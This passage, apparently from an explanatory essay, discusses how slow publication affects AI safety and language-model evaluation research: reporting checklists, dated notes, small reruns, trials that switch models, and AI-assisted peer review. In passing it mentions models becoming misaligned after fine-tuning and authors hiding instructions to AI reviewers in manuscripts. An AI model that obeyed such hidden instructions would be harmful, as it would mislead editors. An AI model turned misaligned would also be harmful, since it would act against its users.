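The arrangement has weaknesses. Iacono acknowledges that he didn't measure whether there are enough qualified referees for it, and the numbers from AAAI are not encouraging. Mistakes in the preprint can also spread for months before a referee sees them. The journal version then tends to attract fresh attention as if the results were new. Prasad noted that the Nature Medicine comparison was "making a splash online" in June with measurements from February and earlier. The layered arrangement works only if readers can tell which parts describe the present and which parts the authors expect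 to last.

Combining several publication routes still seems better than choosing one, because safety findings differ so much in how soon and how fully they should be published. If researchers discover a serious fault in a widely used chatbot, they should tell the developer at once and publish a short account as soon as that is safe. Waiting for a journal would leave users exposed. But publishing instructions for an attack that still works could be worse than the delay, so researchers may have to keep some details private for a while.

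Measurements of how often current models misbehave also belong in a dated preprint or an evaluator's regular reports. They are most useful when somebody repeats the same test on each new model, as METR does with its time horizons. Few journals would want to publish updated results every few months, and most readers wouldn't want to wait for them.

A demonstration that something *can* go wrong suits a general-science journal much better. It loses little value when a new model comes out, and a surprising claim deserves close review of its controls and grading. Many people who need to know about it, such as officials and researchers in other fields, don't read machine-learning conference papers. Explanations of why models misbehave also benefit from slow review, since a missing control experiment can invalidate them, but a specialist journal or conference may be a better choice for these if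 its referees know the methods well.

Science and Nature are a poor source of follow-up results, though. Both are very selective, and a paper reporting that the latest model no longer misbehaves would probably struggle to be accepted. A regulator needs that result as much as the original warning, but if it relied mainly on these two journals, it would see many warnings and few reports of fixes.

The case for full journal review is strongest for studies of how people use chatbots. These studies raise questions of ethics, recruitment and statistics that referees in medicine and psychology know how to judge, and they are expensive to repeat. Skipping review would also save a smaller share of the total time than it would for a benchmark. Researchers can still post a preprint on the day they submit.

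## What can authors, referees and journals do about it?

Most of the proposed remedies make it easier to see how old a model is, but only AI-assisted review would help journals publish faster.

| Remedy | Who has to act | What it does about delay |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the exact model, date and settings | Authors, and editors who enforce it | Makes it visible |
| A dated note at acceptance | Authors, at the editor's request | Makes it visible |
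| A small planned rerun | Authors | Shows whether newer models change the result |
| Trials that can switch models | Trial teams | Makes the newest tested model more recent |
| Updates after publication | Authors and journals | Adds newer results to an old paper |
| AI-assisted review | Journals | Shortens part of the review |

### Naming the model, the date and the settings

The cheapest remedy is more precise wording. Here is an invented sentence from an abstract:

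> Large language models are unsafe for triage, with an error rate of 40%.

A more precise version would be:

> Model K-4 made errors in 40% of 300 written triage cases in May 2026, with its reasoning mode off.

The second version, like Iacono's dated sentence about GPT-4o, will stay true after new models are released. It also drops the word "unsafe", because an error rate on written cases can't by itself show that a model is unsafe. The methods section can give the full snapshot name, the dates of testing, the instructions to the model and whether it could search the web. Making these changes takes a few minutes, but the new sentence sounds less important, which may be why many authors prefer the old kind.

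Few authors report this much. Only seven of Iacono's 40 records identified the model precisely. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21% of full texts about models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of AI scoring of manuscripts, sets a good example. It gives the snapshot as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 and links to an archived copy of OpenAI's page about the model, which readers can still read if OpenAI takes the original down.

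Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are:

- the exact model version, as the developer names it
- the "capability frame", meaning whether the paper claims to describe the frontier, models in ordinary use or one tier of a model family
- whether the reasoning mode was on, if the model has one

The second item has to fit the first. A team that tested the small model gpt-5.4-mini would fail this requirement if it claimed to describe frontier models, but could pass if it claimed to describe models in ordinary use. The three items take up about two sentences in a paper. If a submission lacks any of them, Gringras and Salahshoor want the journal to reject it before it goes to referees.

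The test date is on the full list but not among the core items. Yet under a separate specification of the same checklist, editors should reject papers for a missing version or date, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two rules. The date seems to belong in the core, because without it readers can't tell whether a model was already old when the team tested it. Missing dates were also the audit's biggest weakness.

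Iacono's "model-currency statement" covers a longer period. In this template paragraph, authors give the test dates, models and settings, and say what kind of claim they are making. They also list relevant releases since the data were final, say whether they reran anything and what happened, and give a date or event for the next review or say that they plan none.

Iacono completed the statement for his own paper, which he had written with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. He listed two Google models announced four days after his data cutoff and explained that they didn't affect his counts. But he couldn't name the exact version of GPT-5.6 he used, because ChatGPT didn't show it. Authors who want to report the exact version usually have to test through an API. When a question is about the consumer product itself, the best they can do is give the product name, the dates and whatever settings they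 can see.

### Rules that authors already ignore

Another checklist won't help much if journals don't enforce it. Several medical reporting guidelines, including CONSORT-AI for trials and TRIPOD-LLM for studies of language models, already require researchers to identify the model. In an audit by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, 58 randomised trials named a model, but half of those gave no version in the title or abstract. The team thinks journals could solve this by enforcing the existing guidelines at submission.

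The true failure rate is probably below half. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, about 3% of abstracts included a test date, but 18% of full texts did, and some of the trials may also name the version in their methods sections. That would satisfy the guidelines but wouldn't help people who read only the abstract.

Reporting has also improved. Across all study types, the share of records that named a model and specified its version rose from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026. The guidelines may explain little of this increase, since authors who write "GPT-4o" instead of "ChatGPT" are being more specific whether or not they have read a checklist.

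Compulsory checklists take time and can also misdirect authors' effort. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues that when good habits such as preregistration become universal requirements, authors put effort into looking rigorous and neglect things nobody rewards, such as better theory. For example, a team could complete all 13 items of VERSIO-AI without having asked a useful question.

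There is no direct evidence yet that VERSIO-AI or the model-currency statement changes what authors write or what readers believe. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028. They point out that a smaller gap by then wouldn't show that the checklist caused it.

### A dated note at acceptance

Iacono also suggests that editors ask for a short "frontier note" when they accept a paper about current abilities or products. The authors would list the important releases since they finished testing and say which conclusions those might affect. They don't have to run new tests, so they can write the note even if they can't access the newer model.

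The paper on emergent misalignment would have been a good candidate. A note in November 2025 could have read roughly like this:

> OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. We could not fine-tune it, so we do not know whether the effect is stronger in newer models. This does not affect our finding that GPT-4o can become misaligned.

Those three sentences would have corrected the impression that GPT-4.1 was the most recent model. They would probably have taken less than an hour to write and check.

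Iacono asks only for releases from the same model family, which is too narrow for some papers. If a team claims that AI can't do something, a release from any developer could prove it wrong. Authors also have an incentive to write that no new model affects their conclusions, but an editor can at least ask them to justify that claim.

### A small rerun before submission

A rerun gives some evidence about newer models, while a frontier note contains the authors' guesses. Iacono proposes that authors plan a "sentinel bridge", a test of a successor model on a small part of the study, but only for claims that are important and likely to change.

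Authors can preregister the rerun before the newer model exists. In the plan, they can list the cases to use and give a rule for choosing the model, such as "the developer's newest public model one month before submission".

The number of cases depends on how large a change the team wants to detect. Suppose the old model made errors in 40% of cases, as in the invented abstract, and the team wants to know whether the new one has halved that rate. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The standard formula for the number of cases per model is then:

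**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)² = 78.4**

So each model needs 79 cases. The first bracket comes from the two accepted risks, the second reflects how much the error rates vary by chance, and the last is the size of the change. Smaller changes need far more cases:

| Error rate in old and new model | Cases per model |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | about 80 |
| 40% and 30% | about 350 |
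| 4% and 2% | about 1,140 |

The team may need fewer cases if it tests both models on the same ones. For example, the newer model might correct the older one's mistakes in 25% of all cases and make new mistakes in 5%. The error rate would still fall from 40% to 20%, but the team would need only about 57 cases.

At the prices used earlier for reruns during review, 80 answers from one model would cost about $2, excluding the text the model produces while reasoning. Having three physicians rate each answer would add about $1,800. A small rerun is therefore very cheap for an automated benchmark and affordable for many expert-graded studies. However, it is poorly suited to studying rare but dangerous failures, as the last row of the table shows.

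Retesting only the cases a model failed can also mislead, which is a risk with Iacono's recommendation to choose borderline cases, difficult ones and important failures. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of failing each case, fails 40 out of 100, and the team reruns only those 40. The same model would get about 24 of them right, so a new model of equal ability would look like a big improvement. Authors can avoid this by rerunning the old model too, or by choosing cases using something they knew before the first test, such as whether the case was an emergency.

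A rerun on a newer model makes the evidence more recent, though it doesn't speed up publication. In the invented seventeen-month example, the original model was seven months old at submission. If the team added a model released one month before submission, that model would be 11 months old at publication. The other results would still come from the older model. It is also unclear how well a rerun of a few dozen cases predicts the result of a full rerun, which Iacono lists as a question for future research.

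### Studies designed for models that change

Bin Tareaf's team suggests two changes to clinical trials. Researchers could commit to the newest available model when they register the trial and adapt from there, or they could treat the model as a replaceable part of the service they are testing. The first helps if researchers choose old models, and the second if the trials are slow. Both are worth trying, even though the team's data don't show which problem is bigger.

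Researchers can replace a model partway through a trial without ruining the comparison if they compare people only with others who joined at the same time. For example, a trial could recruit 600 people over 18 months and switch to the newest model every six months. In each period, 100 people would get the chatbot and 100 wouldn't. Combining the results from the three periods would show whether the service helps people, and the last model would be only about six months old when recruitment ends.

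This design gives less certainty about each model. With a third of the participants, the margin of error for a single model is about 1.7 times as wide as for the whole trial. The ethics committee would also have to approve the rule for switching before anyone knew what the later models were like. Researchers would probably have to run safety checks before each switch, which would take time. The design suits a hospital deciding whether to offer a chatbot at all, but it is a bad way to find out whether GPT-5.2 in particular gives dangerous advice.

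Automated studies can test several generations of models at once. Testing three successive models from one developer shows whether a fault is shrinking, which will be more useful in two years than a ranking of three models released in the same month. But trends can break, and o1's results suggested that the trend in Zhou's Nature paper had done so.

Authors can also help later researchers by including an open-weight model in their tests and keeping a copy of it. If later researchers rerun the test on that copy and get the old result, they know they have reproduced the method correctly. If they then get a different result on a newer model, the difference is more likely to come from the model. Running an extra model on a small benchmark costs little, but large models need expensive hardware.

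Better designs don't help researchers who can't afford current models. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that funders pay for API access and make grants conditional on proper reporting. They fear that otherwise only a few well-funded groups with close industry ties will test the best models thoroughly, while independent academics use older free ones. They haven't estimated how much the funding would help, but theirs is one of the few proposals that could change which models researchers choose.

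### Updating a paper after publication

Iacono suggests dated updates for preregistered studies, and authors could continue these after publication. They would decide beforehand what triggers an update, such as the release of a major successor to the tested model or the tested model's retirement.

Preprint servers make this easy, but few journals besides Qeios seem to number their versions. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Lifecycle of Scientific Manuscripts* (Domingo, 2026), a Qeios article, is marked "v1" on its first page, which also shows that it appeared as a preprint on 18 January 2026 and received peer approval on 17 July, 180 days later. The label doesn't show how often Qeios authors publish a second version, or how carefully referees check one.

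Traditional journals publish corrections, as Nature did for the model-collapse paper, but corrections are for mistakes. Journals would need a separate kind of notice for findings that still hold for the old model but not for the new one. Someone would have to check whether a finding held for the new model, and the authors may have moved to other jobs by then.

Public code can reduce that work. Bin Tareaf's team released code that repeats its audit, from the PubMed search to the analysis, so anyone can update the figures as new papers appear. A similar program could send a paper's test questions to each new model. Someone would still have to update the program when developers remove settings such as temperature, and add new questions in case developers had trained their models on the public ones.

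Readers can check a paper themselves with FRONTIERLAG, a free tool built by Gringras and Salahshoor. A reader enters the paper's DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication, and the tool estimates how far the tested model was behind the frontier. The estimate doesn't show whether the paper's conclusion still holds.

### AI referees

King and Worthington compared AI-written and human reviews of 124 manuscripts. The manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on papers before authors submit them to a journal. The service produced 134 human reviews between 2019 and 2026, and 65 of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated their reviews as high or very high quality.

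Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript with the same instructions as the human experts and no other tools. It also reviewed each one with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then judged each pair of reviews twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the AI review with web access won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner. Three former journal editors, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. A separate check of the reviews' claims against the manuscripts found errors in 5.5% of assessments for the AI reviews without web access and 15.9% for the human reviews.

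Turner (2026) points out in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington rewrote the human ones in the AI's style, which addresses the concern that an AI judge might simply favor AI writing. The editors hadn't read the manuscripts, but giving GPT-5.5 the full manuscript made little difference. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the AI won at least 132 comparisons in that check and the human reviewers won none.

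In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, the sociologist Hendrik Erz (2026) reports further criticisms from other researchers, who say that the manuscripts were nearly all quantitative and that the editors may not have been experts in the manuscripts' subjects. These are good reasons not to assume the same result in every field, but they don't explain the difference in error rates.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. Dolan describes a study of 119 BMJ Open manuscripts in which human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In early results from other BMJ submissions, presented at the Peer Review Congress, AI reviews scored 4.0 for constructiveness, compared with 3.0 for human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews covered more of the human referees' concerns than a single referee did, mostly because they were longer.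 King and Worthington's AI reviews also beat human reviews of similar length, so the results may differ because of the model or how each study measured quality.

King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers, or whether AI can help editors decide what to publish. They worry that widespread AI review could narrow the range of research and give a few AI companies too much influence over science. Authors may also try to cheat, for example by hiding instructions to the AI in their manuscripts. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes this weakness.

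AI reports would certainly arrive sooner. AI Agent Research Hub's *AI Review Pilot at AAAI-26* says the AI reviews of all 22,977 papers at that conference took 24 hours. If the reports at Science came a day after screening and the editor decided at once, the journal would cut about seven weeks from its 64-day median for a first decision after review, or a fifth of the eight months from submission to publication.

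But an AI referee can't recruit patients or run a missing experiment for the authors, and a better report doesn't shorten their revision. It could make the revision longer, since AI reviews tend to make a recommendation for almost every weakness they list.

Some papers may save more time in later rounds of review. When referees asked for changes to a paper proposing AI as a quality check in peer review, Turner and two colleagues revised it in less than a week. The revision then spent more than six months in review because at least one referee was unavailable or didn't respond. An AI check of the revision would have removed most of that delay if the editor had been willing to rely on it.

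King and Worthington also suggest giving authors some of the criticism before they submit. A journal would publish its review prompt, and authors would use it to improve the paper, then submit the paper with the final AI review and a letter explaining where they disagree with it. The authors might still need months for new experiments, but they could start at once instead of waiting for referees to ask. They might also learn to write whatever the prompt rewards. In Turner's account of the proposal, the editor guards against this by running a second AI review with a secret prompt, and calls in human referees for hard cases.

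Journals could also use AI in more modest ways. The planned Alignment journal for AI alignment research lists finding qualified referees without conflicts of interest among the jobs software could help with. This could shorten the search while leaving the judgement to people, though busy experts may still decline.

AAAI added its AI reviews to the human ones, so its pilot can't show how much time a journal would save by replacing some referees with AI. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* recommends that journals run experiments to measure how AI review affects speed, the accuracy of decisions and the treatment of unusual work. Treatment of unusual work matters for AI safety because an important paper may describe a kind of failure that no earlier paper has reported.
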